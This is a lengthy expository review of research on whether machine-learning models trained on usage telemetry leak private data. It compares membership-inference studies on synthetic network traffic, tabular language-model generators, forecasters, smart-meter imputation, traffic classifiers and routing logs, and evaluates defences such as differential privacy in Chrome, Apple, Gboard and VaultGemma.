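Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much one record can change the result, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. The three traffic studies reached different results on whether it works, mostly because they differed in where they added the noise and what their tests looked for. Tran and colleagues found that it barely affected extraction or membership detection. Jin and colleagues found that it improved privacy by 25 percent on average and made the traffic 46 percent less realistic, with many exceptions. Chu and colleagues found that it made their test fail completely on NetSSM but had no effect on the test for NetShare or NetDiffusion.

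| Study and generator | Where the noise went | What the guarantee covered | What the test looked for | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, NetSSM | Chosen header fields in the training data, not addresses | Values in those fields | One capture | Little or none |
| Jin and colleagues, NetShare | Training | One connection | All of a source's traffic | Varied |
| Jin and colleagues, NetDPSyn | Summary tables | One packet | All of a source's traffic | Worse than a coin flip at ε = 2, varied at 10 and 20 |
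| Chu and colleagues, NetSSM | Every step of training | One capture | One capture | Reduced to guessing |
| Chu and colleagues, NetShare | Only the last ten passes of training | One training sample | One capture | None |
| Chu and colleagues, NetDiffusion | Every step of training | One training sample | One capture | None, but the test had already failed without noise |

In the work of Tran's team, NetSSM still trained on real addresses and on packets in their real order, with noise added to only a few accompanying numbers. As expected, the noise made those numbers less revealing, but there was no reason for it to stop the model from memorizing addresses.

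The NetSSM result from Chu's team is the clearest case, because the privacy guarantee covered what the test tried to detect. At all four settings, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 4, the share of members detected fell from at least 90 percent to about 50 percent, while the false-positive rate rose to about the same level.

The NetShare result from Chu's team can't be evidence against differential privacy. With ε at 0.1, the formula limits any test's true-positive rate to about 1.1 times its false-positive rate. On traffic from Ubuntu computers, their test caught 99 percent of the members with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero, which is impossible if the whole training process was private at that level. This probably happened because the researchers started with a NetShare model that had already finished training without noise, then trained it for ten more passes with noise. Adding noise at the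 end doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Chu's team blames mode collapse, in which a GAN keeps producing a few typical values. That may explain why the output had so little variety, but it can't explain how the test exceeded a mathematical limit that applies to any model design. NetShare's own method avoids the problem by doing the early training on public data, and Jin and colleagues followed it.

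#### Hiding a packet or hiding a person

*NetDPSyn* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates traffic records without training a model. It first merges rare values, for example by grouping seldom-seen IP addresses into blocks of four. It then counts how often each value occurs, such as each port number, and how often selected pairs of values occur together. Finally, it adds noise to the counts and composes new records that fit the noisy counts. The paper's preliminary check with a basic membership test suggested that the noise is an effective defense.

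The differential privacy guarantee in NetDPSyn covers a single log entry, which does little to hide a person whose habits show up across thousands of packets. TraceBleed looks for these habits. Jin and colleagues stress that its success against some differentially private generators does not violate their guarantees, which do not cover all of a source's traffic.

Jin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy with NetShare, extending the guarantee to each source. At ε = 7, the generator never produced a connection longer than one packet, while connections in the real traffic averaged nearly five packets and the longest had 3,444. The output was this poor even though the guarantee barely limited how often a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate could detect that a source was in the training data. But the experiment used one generator and one short sample of traffic. Hiding one source takes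 less noise relative to the signal when there are more sources, so a provider with millions of customers might get a usable result.

The teams also disagree about how much noise harms the output. Chu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on noisy synthetic traffic usually did at least as well as those trained on synthetic traffic without noise, partly because the noise-free traffic was itself poor training data. The classifiers had to identify which of three video-call services a recording came from. Most of those trained on either kind of synthetic traffic did little better than guessing, while one trained on real traffic was right 76 percent of the time.

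### Strings of digits in tables

Companies usually store usage data as tables with one row for each event, and many generators can imitate any table. Some of the newest generators are language models, which write a row as text, one piece at a time. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models copy digits from their training rows.

The LevAtt test needs only the synthetic table. It writes out a real row as a string of characters and finds the synthetic row that takes the fewest single-character changes to match it. An unusually close match suggests that the real row was in the training data. If a real flow record shows 4,096,220 bytes and a synthetic one shows 1,096,220, the values are three million bytes apart. A test that compares values would show little resemblance, but as strings they differ in only one of seven digits.

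Ward and colleagues first gave models 32 to 128 rows from each of 35 public tables as examples in a prompt and asked for more rows like them. Average leakage was modest, with an AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test) of 0.63 for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, 0.58 for the table model TabPFN-v2 and 0.54 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. But in the 20 worst of 315 runs, LLaMA and TabPFN-v2 both had an average AUC of 0.97, and LevAtt caught 64 percent of LLaMA's example rows and 57 percent of TabPFN-v2's with no false alarms. In some runs it identified every row correctly while tests that compare values did no better than guessing.

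Models fine-tuned on whole tables leaked less. RealTabFormer was again the worst, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.70 on five tables, and LevAtt identified 17 to 35 percent of its training rows at a 10 percent false-positive rate. RealTabFormer has a safeguard against generating rows too close to real ones, but it measures closeness by value. For the other fine-tuned language models, the AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. Two older generators that produce a whole row at once, CT-GAN and TVAE, showed no leakage, but the test covered only copied digits. Sun and colleagues cite work by Theresa Stadler and others in which an attacker could tell with high confidence that a record was in CT-GAN's training data.

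The paper claims that leakage grows with model size, but its results support this only weakly. Among the models given examples in a prompt, the largest leaked the most, but the small TabPFN-v2 leaked more than GPT-4o-mini. Among the fine-tuned models, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral leaked less than RealTabFormer, which is built on the much smaller GPT-2.

Row length matters more for metadata. In an experiment with artificial tables that varied the number of digits per row but kept the statistical pattern the same, LevAtt became more accurate as rows grew longer and leveled off at about 100 digits. The invented flow record of the household that contacted the alcohol helpline has 54 digits with the date written in numbers, so a table of flow records falls in the range where longer rows still leak more. Identifiers and precise timestamps add digits quickly. As with TraceBleed, the amount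 of output also mattered. LevAtt's AUC against RealTabFormer rose by up to 20 percentage points when there were ten times as many synthetic rows as training rows.

Ward and colleagues tried several defenses. Changing random digits after generation hid the copies but distorted the data. A better method made the model somewhat more likely to choose a digit other than the most probable one during generation. This cut LevAtt's AUC from as much as 0.79 to 0.55 with almost no loss of quality. But they had raised the strength of the adjustment until LevAtt failed, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work against other tests. Training with differential privacy, at ε = 10, also defeated LevAtt on every table where the model could be used, but a classifier trained on the output did no better than guessing. Such training can't protect records that someone puts in a prompt, because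 the model isn't trained on them.

### How far small public datasets resemble commercial telemetry

None of these researchers had a company's own telemetry. Ward's team fine-tuned models on tables about things like house prices and shellfish. The traffic datasets are more relevant but small, and several come from laboratories. Chu's team used two datasets. One records a testbed of 14 target computers, and all its Mac traffic came from a single IP address. The other records small computers in 15 homes that played a prerecorded video into calls. Jin's team judged between 45 and 217 sources in each dataset, and its Japanese sample lasted 23 seconds.

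These studies probably overstate the risk to any one customer. When a dataset has few devices, each address repeats constantly and is easier to memorize, so results for a handful of MAC addresses don't show what a model would retain from a million homes. Picking a source out of 45 is also much easier than picking one out of a million. If only one candidate in a thousand were in the training data, a test with TraceBleed's precision on these samples would produce mostly false positives.

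Other differences would make a source-level test more effective. A provider holds months of records for each household rather than seconds, so the test could draw on far more evidence. Real people also have more distinctive habits than a computer that plays the same video in every call. The researchers released at most ten times as much synthetic data as they had trained on, but a company that lets customers query its generator directly may not limit how much they can generate.

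## Do models that only classify, predict or recommend leak the behavior they learned from?

Most models trained on usage records don't write new records. A fraud detector returns a score, an electricity forecaster returns tomorrow's expected demand, and an online shop's recommender returns a ranked list of products. These models can't output a real address, as some generators of synthetic traffic do, because their output formats don't include addresses. This makes extraction much harder and gives developers some reason to consider these models safer.

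Even a narrow output can show how well the model fits a record, and most membership tests rely on this. If a fraud detector gives one payment a 99.97 percent chance of being genuine and a similar payment a 93 percent chance, the first may have scored higher because it was in the training data.

### Shopping records

Most later tests build on a method from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016). The researchers studied classifiers that return a probability for each category a record might belong to. Without looking inside the model they were testing, they trained reference models to imitate it, then trained another classifier to tell from the tested model's probabilities alone whether a record was in its training data.

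In one experiment, researchers gave 10,000 retail records to Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services, which built classifiers without disclosing what kind of model they used. A test of whether a given record was in the training data had a median accuracy of 94 percent on the Google models and 74 percent on the Amazon ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy on the Google models was still 90 percent when the researchers trained their reference models on invented records. For models trained on Texas hospital records, accuracy was over 70 percent.

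These accuracies are averages for models with small training sets. The researchers linked the leaks to overfitting, which the services gave customers little or no way to control. A company that trains carefully on data from millions of customers should leak less about each of them. But the experiment showed that a model can reveal who was in its training data without outputting any of the records.

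Shokri and colleagues counted as a leak only what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. They excluded general patterns because no useful model can avoid revealing them. For example, if a model learns that people with a certain shopping pattern tend to be pregnant, anyone can apply that pattern to any shopper, including those whose data the developer never used.

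### Electricity use and brain signals

A forecasting model uses one stretch of readings to predict the next. To train it, a developer usually cuts each customer's history into short, overlapping records, so one customer contributes thousands. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) compared how easily a test could detect one such record in the training data with how easily it could detect a whole person or customer.

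The researchers used one minute of brain activity from each of 100 hospital patients and about 20 months of hourly electricity use from each of 100 customers in Portugal. Each record held 100 readings and the 20 that followed, and each patient or customer had 14,881 records. In each run, the researchers trained forecasters on 20 patients or customers and tried to tell those 20 apart from 20 others. They tested two forecaster designs, the long-established LSTM and the newer N-HiTS.

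Brain signals are a useful extreme case because they differ so much from person to person, though they aren't metadata. The electricity data is much closer to ordinary telemetry. The paper calls the electricity customers households, but the researchers excluded any whose average use was below 200 kilowatts. That is hundreds of times what a home uses, so most of the customers were probably businesses.

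The table shows the best result from several tests, averaged over five runs. For the third column, the tester trained reference models on data from the same 40 people or customers, as a developer checking its own model could. For the last column, the tester trained them only on other people's data.

| Data and model | Single records caught, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | People or customers caught with no false alarms | The same, with reference models from other people's data |
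|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signals, N-HiTS | 23% | 100% | 42% |
| Brain signals, LSTM | 4% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 7% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 5% | 38% | 9% |

A customer is easier to detect than a single record because weak evidence adds up. Suppose each record multiplies the odds that a customer was in the training data by only 1.01. A hundred independent records would multiply the odds by 2.7, and a thousand would multiply them by about 21,000. Johansson and colleagues combined the scores of each person's records in this way. Overlapping records aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller, but it was still large. One version of LiRA detected 7 percent of the single brain-signal records and every patient. A developer who tested only single records would have greatly underestimated the risk.

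A utility should expect less leakage than the experiment's figures for whole customers suggest. "No false alarms" means none among 20 outsiders, with the threshold set just above the highest-scoring one. On average, about 1 in 21 new outsiders would exceed that threshold, which is far too many in a population of a million. The models also learned from very few people, and both kinds of detection became less successful as the researchers raised the number in training from 10 to 40.

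Overfitting probably also made the tests more successful. The researchers stopped training early to prevent it, but N-HiTS's errors were still about 60 percent larger for new patients than for those in its training data, and about 40 percent larger for new electricity customers.

The researchers report that detection remained strong when the tester had only a small fraction of a person's records. But neighboring records share 119 of their 120 readings, so a random 5 percent of the records would still cover more than 99 percent of the readings. The result therefore doesn't show that a few days of someone's data would be enough for detection.

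Differential privacy helped in a small test on the electricity data. With the most noise the researchers tried, the share of single records caught fell from 7.1 to 3.3 percent, while the forecasting error rose by about a fifth. The researchers reported the amount of noise but not the resulting ε, and they didn't repeat the test for whole customers.

### Gaps in smart-meter readings

Electricity meters sometimes fail to send readings, and companies use models to fill the gaps. In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) tested whether such models reveal anything about the homes they learned from. They used a month of half-hourly readings from each of several thousand London households, and a second dataset from large buildings. Two of the three researchers work at EDF, the French electricity company.

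The membership test hid one day from a month of a household's data and had the model fill it in. A similar model, trained on other data, filled in the same day. If the tested model's error was much smaller than the other model's, the test flagged the household as probably part of the tested model's training data. Using the tested model's error alone was no better than guessing.

The comparison gave an AUC of 0.65 to 0.77 for models trained from scratch, and 0.85 to 0.90 for models first trained on public data and then fine-tuned on private data. The second result assumes that the tester has the model as it was before fine-tuning, which favors the tester. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, the test identified 56 to 75 percent of the members of the fine-tuning data. The researchers call this false-positive rate low, though it means wrongly flagging one in ten households that were not in the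 data.

They then tried attribute inference, which means learning something about the readings themselves. They hid 12 hours of a household's readings, had the model fill them in, and looked for peaks. A sharp peak often means someone has turned on an appliance such as an oven, so the timing of peaks can show when people are at home and awake.

Models trained on the household's data found 87 to 92 percent of the real peaks, to within an hour, and 75 to 80 percent of the peaks they predicted were real. Models of the same design trained on other households found 48 to 57 percent of the real peaks, and 40 to 45 percent of their predictions were right. The second set of figures shows how much anyone could guess from general habits, such as cooking in the evening. By the standard of Shokri and colleagues, only the difference between the two sets is a leak.

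That difference is overstated because the researchers measured it only on households for which the membership test had succeeded. The test picks out households whose gaps the tested model fills unusually well, so the model would be expected to predict their peaks better too.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers scored each household's risk from a part of the month that the tester could see, then tried to infer peaks in a part the tester couldn't see. Precision was 10 to 15 percentage points higher for the quarter of households with the highest scores than for all households. The scores also correlated with precision, at 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the model, but the published significance levels imply that each correlation rests on only about 15 data points. A model that reveals a household's presence in its training data plausibly also reveals its habits, and a developer could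 use the membership test to find the households most at risk. But the tester needed the rest of the household's readings for that month, which few strangers would have.

### Location records

Location is one of the most sensitive kinds of telemetry, and companies use it to predict where people will go next and to recommend places. Shokri and colleagues included location traces in their test data. Johansson and colleagues say forecasters still need testing on GPS traces, among other data. They found that forecasters leaked more when trained on brain signals than on electricity use, which they attribute partly to brain signals being more individual and more finely measured. People's movements are also highly individual, so a model trained on precise location traces may leak more than the electricity forecasters did. That would also depend on how many people's traces it learned from and how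 precisely their positions were recorded.

Recommenders can hold personal behavior more directly. Many of them learn a separate list of numbers for each user, which summarizes that user's past choices so that the model can rank new options. These numbers clearly describe a particular person, even without a membership test. The model's privacy depends heavily on who can access them. A developer who deletes the original browsing or location log but keeps the numbers still has a profile of every user.

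### Traffic classifiers that relied on addresses

Network operators use classifiers to sort traffic, for example to give video calls priority or to spot malicious software. Researchers have trained many such classifiers on raw packet bytes and reported accuracies above 90 percent. Recent work has found that much of this accuracy came from identifiers that happened to match the right answers in the datasets.

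Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed the field and ran 348 experiments on two leading classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC. Each time, they hid or scrambled certain packet fields, retrained the classifier and measured how well it recognized ten websites, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Some of the scrambled fields are obvious identifiers, such as the addresses of the two machines. Others are specific to a connection. For example, each connection numbers its data from a random starting point, so its packets carry similar numbers. If some of those packets are in the training data and others in the test data, a classifier can recognize the connection without learning anything about the website.

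Two later studies looked for the same effect with different methods. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers with and without addresses and ports. It found that many combinations of addresses and ports occurred with only one application, so a classifier that learned the combination could identify the application from it. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) set the IP addresses to zero and retrained the classifiers. The table gives accuracy for the first study and, for the two later ones, a score that counts every category equally.

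| Study | Fields hidden or scrambled | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | Addresses and ports | 96% → 51% | 90% → 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Addresses, ports and protocol | 85% → 60% | 93% → 74% |
| Yu and colleagues | IP addresses | 82% → 35% | 99% → 99% |

The last row combines two datasets, one for each classifier. YaTC's unchanged score shows that a classifier can sometimes do just as well without addresses if it trains without them. But when Yu and colleagues trained YaTC with real addresses and zeroed them only in the test data, its score fell by 11 points. They warn against treating such a drop as a measure of what the model learned from the addresses, because part of it may come from unfamiliar input.

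A better measure is how much a classifier's accuracy improves when the test data contains addresses from its training data. When Yu and colleagues raised the overlap in source addresses between training and test data from 0 to 100 percent, accuracy rose by 32 to 33 percentage points. After they masked the identifiers, the gain was about 8 points. They also tested YaTC on connections started by computers that were not in its training data, and its score on one dataset fell from 78 to 23 percent.

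These results prove that the models had encoded identifiers and relied on them, so a developer would be wrong to say that such a classifier had learned only general patterns of traffic. The results don't prove that an outsider could recover the addresses. The classifier returns only a category, such as a website, and the studies measured only how well it assigned those categories. Many of the addresses probably belonged to web servers and were already public.

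The drop in performance on unfamiliar computers is still a warning, because a source-level membership test relies on this kind of difference. The size of the drop may be specific to these datasets, several of which come from laboratories where one computer may have run only a few applications. A developer can measure the drop on its own data by comparing the classifier's error on customers in the training set with its error on other customers.

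Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found a more basic mistake. Many of the classifiers were meant to work on encrypted traffic, but 98.9 percent of the sessions in one widely used dataset were unencrypted, as were 94.7 percent in another. Some of those sessions would have carried readable content, so researchers who believed they were training on encrypted data may have trained on content. They could have checked with a short script that counts the encrypted sessions.

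#### Classifiers without identifiers

Developers can often build traffic classifiers without using addresses. Liu and colleagues masked addresses and ports, and their classifier still identified the correct website for 90 percent of connections. It relied mostly on the unencrypted setup information in the first packet. When the researchers scrambled that packet's contents, accuracy fell to 61 percent.

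*FlowCLIP* (Choi, 2026) gave a model only the size, direction and timing of up to 30 packets per connection. The model learned from one week of traffic on an internet provider's backbone network, then chose among 1,915 labels for each connection, nearly all of them domain names. It was right for 81 percent of connections in the following week and about 70 percent in the two weeks after that, although it did much worse on rare domains.

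This model never received a customer's address, so it can't have memorized one. But anyone who has the model can apply it to the traffic of people who were not in the training data and infer which sites they visit, much as website fingerprinting does. Under the distinction that Shokri and colleagues drew, this is a risk to everyone whose traffic the model might process rather than a leak of training data. Removing identifiers before training does nothing to reduce that risk.

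### Logs of a language model's own workings

Some telemetry describes the model itself. Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Operators may keep logs of these choices, which contain no text, to balance the load on their machines or find faults.

In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these logs could help someone find out which texts a developer had used for fine-tuning. They used three openly available models and three kinds of text (scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia articles). For each combination of model and kind of text, they fine-tuned four copies of the model on separate sets of text. They treated each copy in turn as the target and used the other three as reference models.

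The baseline was a strong test that combined many signals from the model's output. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it identified between 67 and 94 percent of the fine-tuning texts. Adding the routing logs raised that share in all nine combinations, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. A list of which experts the router had chosen, without the underlying probabilities, helped about as much.

Freezing the router during fine-tuning didn't help, so the router need not have memorized anything itself. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal representation of a text, and the router's choices depend on that representation. Adding noise to the logs reduced the leak but made the logs less useful. In one experiment, the noise that cut the gain from 8.4 to 1.6 points left the logs only loosely correlated with the real load on the experts.

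The logs added fairly little to what the outputs had already revealed. The tester also needed the probability of each token, the model as it was before fine-tuning, and similar text. All the results concern fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about the much larger body of text a model first learns from. The finding matters most to a company that fine-tunes a model on private documents and then shares its routing logs with a monitoring supplier or a wider group of staff, assuming the logs are purely technical.

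The same logs may reveal even more about the model's users. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp, who found that a record of the chosen experts can reveal a substantial amount about the text being processed. A company that deletes its users' prompts but keeps the routing logs could therefore still hold part of what they wrote, and a model trained on those logs would learn from it.

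## Do removing names, pooling records and adding noise solve the problem?

Most developers alter usage records before training on them. They may delete names, swap account numbers for codes, drop unusual entries, pool records or add random noise. Each step prevents some leaks but not others, and only noise provides a calculable limit on what a model can reveal.

### Deleting or replacing identifiers

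Deleting a phone number stops a model from leaking it, since the model can't output a number it never received. But deletion does little against re-identification, because the times, places and sites left in the record may still fit only one person. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), a paper on how Google gathers statistics from its Chrome browser, points out that removing identifiers gives no provable guarantee of privacy, and that a timestamp or linkable code collected with the data can harm privacy more than the data itself.

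A pseudonym keeps all of one person's records together, as a source-level membership test requires. In Tran and colleagues' traffic experiments, pseudonyms only partly weakened the membership tests.

A developer can also break the links between records. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes servers that discard IP addresses on arrival, remove the times and shuffle the records, so Apple can't tell whether two reports came from the same phone. A developer who does this can't train a model that needs sequences, such as which search follows which. The server also can't limit how much one person contributes, so Apple sets that limit on the phone.

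### Keeping only what many customers share

A model can predict a common value from general patterns, but to fit a one-off value it has to store something about that value. Models therefore often memorize unusual records, which is a good reason to drop them. If only one company's staff search for "Heron merger timetable" and the developer discards every phrase that fewer than 50 companies use, the phrase never reaches the model and nobody can extract it later. Atlassian's promise to omit rare phrases offers this kind of protection. But Erlingsson and colleagues observed that developers mostly choose such thresholds by "feel", without an objective justification.

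How well a filter protects people depends largely on whether it counts people or appearances. A single household can make its own address appear often, and frequent addresses were the most likely to reappear in synthetic traffic. A filter that counted appearances would keep those addresses.

Counting people fixes this, but a combination of values can still single someone out even when each value is common, as the Firefox histories did. For example, a nurse's phone might contact a weather service, a bus timetable and a hospital's staff rota at 4:50 every working morning. Thousands of people use each service, so every value passes the filter, but she may be the only person with that routine. Heavy users leave more of these traces than light users. Common values can also be sensitive, since thousands of households may contact the same alcohol helpline.

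The filter also works better on words than on measurements. Almost no two connections carry exactly 4,096,220 bytes, so a strict rule would remove almost every value in the column. The developer has to round the numbers first, which loses detail.

### Totals

Developers use "aggregate" to mean both pooling and adding up. Pooling puts many customers' rows in one table and keeps every row. Adding up replaces the rows with totals, which is far safer, though comparing two totals can still expose someone. Suppose a firm's staff spent 300 minutes on calls to a counseling line in May and 212 in June, and one employee left in between. If the others' calls stayed about the same, the employee who left accounts for about 88 minutes. Thresholds, such as listing only phrases that enough customers use, have the same weakness. If a phrase drops off the list in the month that one customer leaves, that customer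 probably used it.

Random noise helps because nobody can tell whether a change in the total came from a person or from chance. Survey researchers have used a version of the idea since the 1960s. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads lets a second coin choose the answer. Anyone who answers "yes" can therefore say that the coin chose it. If 1,200 of 10,000 people have called the helpline, about 3,100 will answer "yes", and the researcher can still estimate the true share as 2 × (0.31 − 0.25), or 12 percent. Erlingsson and colleagues put the survey's epsilon at about 1.1, so one answer can at most triple the odds that someone is a caller.

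The protection weakens each time the survey is repeated with new coin flips. If one person says "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1 in 700 billion trillion.

### What one guarantee covers

Every epsilon applies to some unit, such as one record, one phone or one person. When several guarantees cover the same person, their epsilons add up, a rule that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states formally. A person with 100 records, each protected at an epsilon of 0.1, may therefore be protected only at an epsilon of 10.

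Suppose a company publishes a single total, the number of connections to a helpline, and adds noise that averages about 10 in size, which gives each connection an epsilon of 0.1. Someone who knows every other household's connections tries to tell from the published total whether one more household is included.

| Connections from that household | Epsilon for the household | Chance of detecting it, at a 1% false-positive rate |
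|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 40 | 4 | 54% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.9% |

The company could truthfully advertise an epsilon of 0.1 in every row, but in the last row the household changes the total by 100, and noise of about 10 can't hide that. When each record gets its own independent noise, the noise partly cancels out, so the sum is an upper limit and the real loss may be lower.

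The company can protect the whole household in two ways. It can count at most, say, ten connections from each household, which undercounts heavy users. Or it can add 100 times as much noise, averaging about 1,000, which would barely affect a national total of several million but would make a town's total of 3,000 too inaccurate to be useful.

### Noise added before the data leaves the device

Google and Apple have both collected usage statistics by having each user's device add noise before reporting, so the companies never hold the true answers. In Google's system, RAPPOR, the browser stores one noisy version of its answer permanently and adds fresh noise each time it reports. Averaging a thousand reports from one browser therefore recovers only the stored version, which is still noisy. For Chrome homepages, epsilon, the limit on privacy loss, was 0.53 for one report and, by the RAPPOR paper's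 formula, about 2 for any number of reports.

That limit holds for a setting that stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of asking people their age in days every day. The answers change so predictably that the reports would eventually reveal the person's age. Someone with several devices or accounts also gives away more than the nominal limit.

Adding noise kept Google from detecting rare values. It collected reports from about 14 million users a day, and its analysis could detect a homepage only if roughly 14,000 of them used it. Fewer than 0.5 percent of 8,616 candidate addresses passed, but those accounted for about 85 percent of homepages. The noise acts as a threshold, but its level follows from a chosen epsilon rather than intuition.

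Apple's guarantee covers a much smaller unit, a single event such as typing one emoji. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, which describes its iOS 11-generation software, lists an epsilon of 4 for emoji, with one report a day; 4 for websites that drain the battery, with two reports a day; and 2 for the types of health data people edit, with one report a day. An epsilon of 4 allows a single report to multiply the odds that a guess is right by up to 55. If a phone reports an emoji every day for a month, its total epsilon could reach 120.

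Tang, Korolova and colleagues had already objected that privacy loss could build up over time. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), they took apart an earlier version of Apple's system and found a privacy loss (epsilon) of 1 or 2 per item but up to 16 per day across four features, with a new allowance every day and no lifetime cap. Apple concedes in its overview that many observations of one user could in theory reveal that person's activity, and it relies on the daily limit and the absence of identifiers to prevent this. That is reasonable, but a person's protection over a year then rests mainly on Apple discarding the links between their reports as promised, because the mathematical guarantee covers only each report.

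The noise Apple adds has little effect on counts of popular items. According to the error formula in the full version of *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, an emoji count based on a million reports would typically be off by about 430. That is less than 1% of the count for an emoji that appears in 50,000 of the reports, but more than the entire count for an emoji that appears in 300.

In 2025 Apple extended the approach to its generative AI features, for users who agree to share analytics. To learn popular requests for custom emoji, it polls phones about fragments of text and sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. For email summaries, a language model writes artificial emails, and each phone reports, with noise, which one most resembles its owner's recent mail. Apple then builds test and training data from the artificial emails chosen most often.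 It gave no epsilon for either method. Emails and typed requests are content, not metadata, and Apple protects them with noise and filtering.

### Training on users' phones

Google's keyboard, Gboard, learned for years without sending typed text to Google. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, federated learning. Google's server sends the current model to phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi. Each phone adjusts the model's numbers to fit its owner's typing and sends the changes back. The server averages the changes from thousands of phones, updates the model and starts again.

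Google therefore has no archive of typed text that a breach could expose. But the changes are derived from what people typed, and the finished model can memorize text like any other model. The 2024 survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* concludes that federated learning helps reduce memorization but that real guarantees require differential privacy.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google added differential privacy to more than 20 keyboard models. Each phone caps the size of its changes to the model, the server adds noise to the sum of about 6,500 phones' changes, and a timer typically keeps a phone from taking part again for two to six days. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, lets the server learn the sum without seeing any single phone's changes. Google used it for only two of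 the models, partly because it made training notably slower.

The guarantee covers everything one phone contributes throughout training, which protects people far better than a guarantee covering a single emoji. Epsilon for the models that rank candidate words ranged from 5.1 for Russian, with an estimated 6.6 million phones, to 9.6 for Portuguese in Portugal, with about 830,000. Having more phones makes it easier to hide each one's contribution.

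An epsilon of 9 makes the protection against membership tests look weaker than it is, because Google calculated it with a δ (the allowance for exceptions) of one in ten billion, and such a small δ raises epsilon. Google also states the guarantee as ρ (rho), which describes this kind of bell-curve noise more fully. By the standard formula for such noise, with the models' ρ of 0.32 to 0.99, a membership test could detect at most 6 to 18 percent of phones at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

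The private models lost very little performance. In four markets, including the United States and Brazil, they replaced neural models that Google had trained without differential privacy. Depending on the market, users picked the suggested word between 0.39 percent less often and 0.19 percent more often, and accuracy rose slightly in all four. The new models also had the advantage of pretraining on public web text, which may hide some of the performance lost to the noise.

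Google has since moved the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it. Special server hardware, called a trusted execution environment, can decrypt the data only to run programs that Google has already published in a public log. Because the server has all the uploads, it can space out each phone's contributions. In a training run of 5,000 rounds, a phone took part at most three times, compared with eight in the old system.

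For an English model, ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which lowers the most a test could catch from about 12 to 5 percent. In a trial with 3.5 million phones in each group, typing speed and how often people corrected words didn't measurably change. But raw typing now leaves the phone, and its secrecy depends on hardware that Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known security limitations.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

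Keyboard models have at most 10 million parameters. *VaultGemma* (Google, 2025) describes a model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the first step at an epsilon of 2. The guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and Google's team counted each copy separately, so adding up the copies could give such a document an epsilon of 14. For the same reason, a person whose details appear on 50 web pages gets even less protection.

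The last column of this table puts the deployments on one scale, using the formulas for membership tests.

| System | What one guarantee covers | Strength | Most a test could catch, at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome homepages | One browser's setting, over any number of reports | ε about 2 | 8% |
| Apple emoji | One typed emoji | ε = 4 | 55% |
| Gboard word ranking, 2023 | Everything from one phone | ε = 5.1 to 9.6 | 6–18% |
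| Gboard English model, 2026 | Everything from one phone | ρ = 0.215 | 5% |
| VaultGemma | One stretch of 1,024 tokens | ε = 2 | 7% |

VaultGemma and the newer Gboard model have similar figures in the last column, but the Gboard figure applies to everything a phone contributes, while the VaultGemma figure applies to a page of text.

The team prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy repeated some text. But VaultGemma answered only 11 percent of the questions on a trivia test correctly, while Gemma 3 of the same size answered 40 percent. The team considers VaultGemma about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training also takes far more memory and time than ordinary training, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes.

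*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested factual accuracy by having models write encyclopedia articles from a title and checking each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 XL, which predates the articles, scored 39.1 percent.

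Researchers fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on newer articles. On AI topics that were mostly new to GPT-J, 32.9 percent of its claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8 percent at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6 percent at the stricter epsilon of 8, where the model showed no measurable gain. VaultGemma's developers warn that calling a model fine-tuned this way "private" gives a false sense of security if the original model had already memorized personal details.

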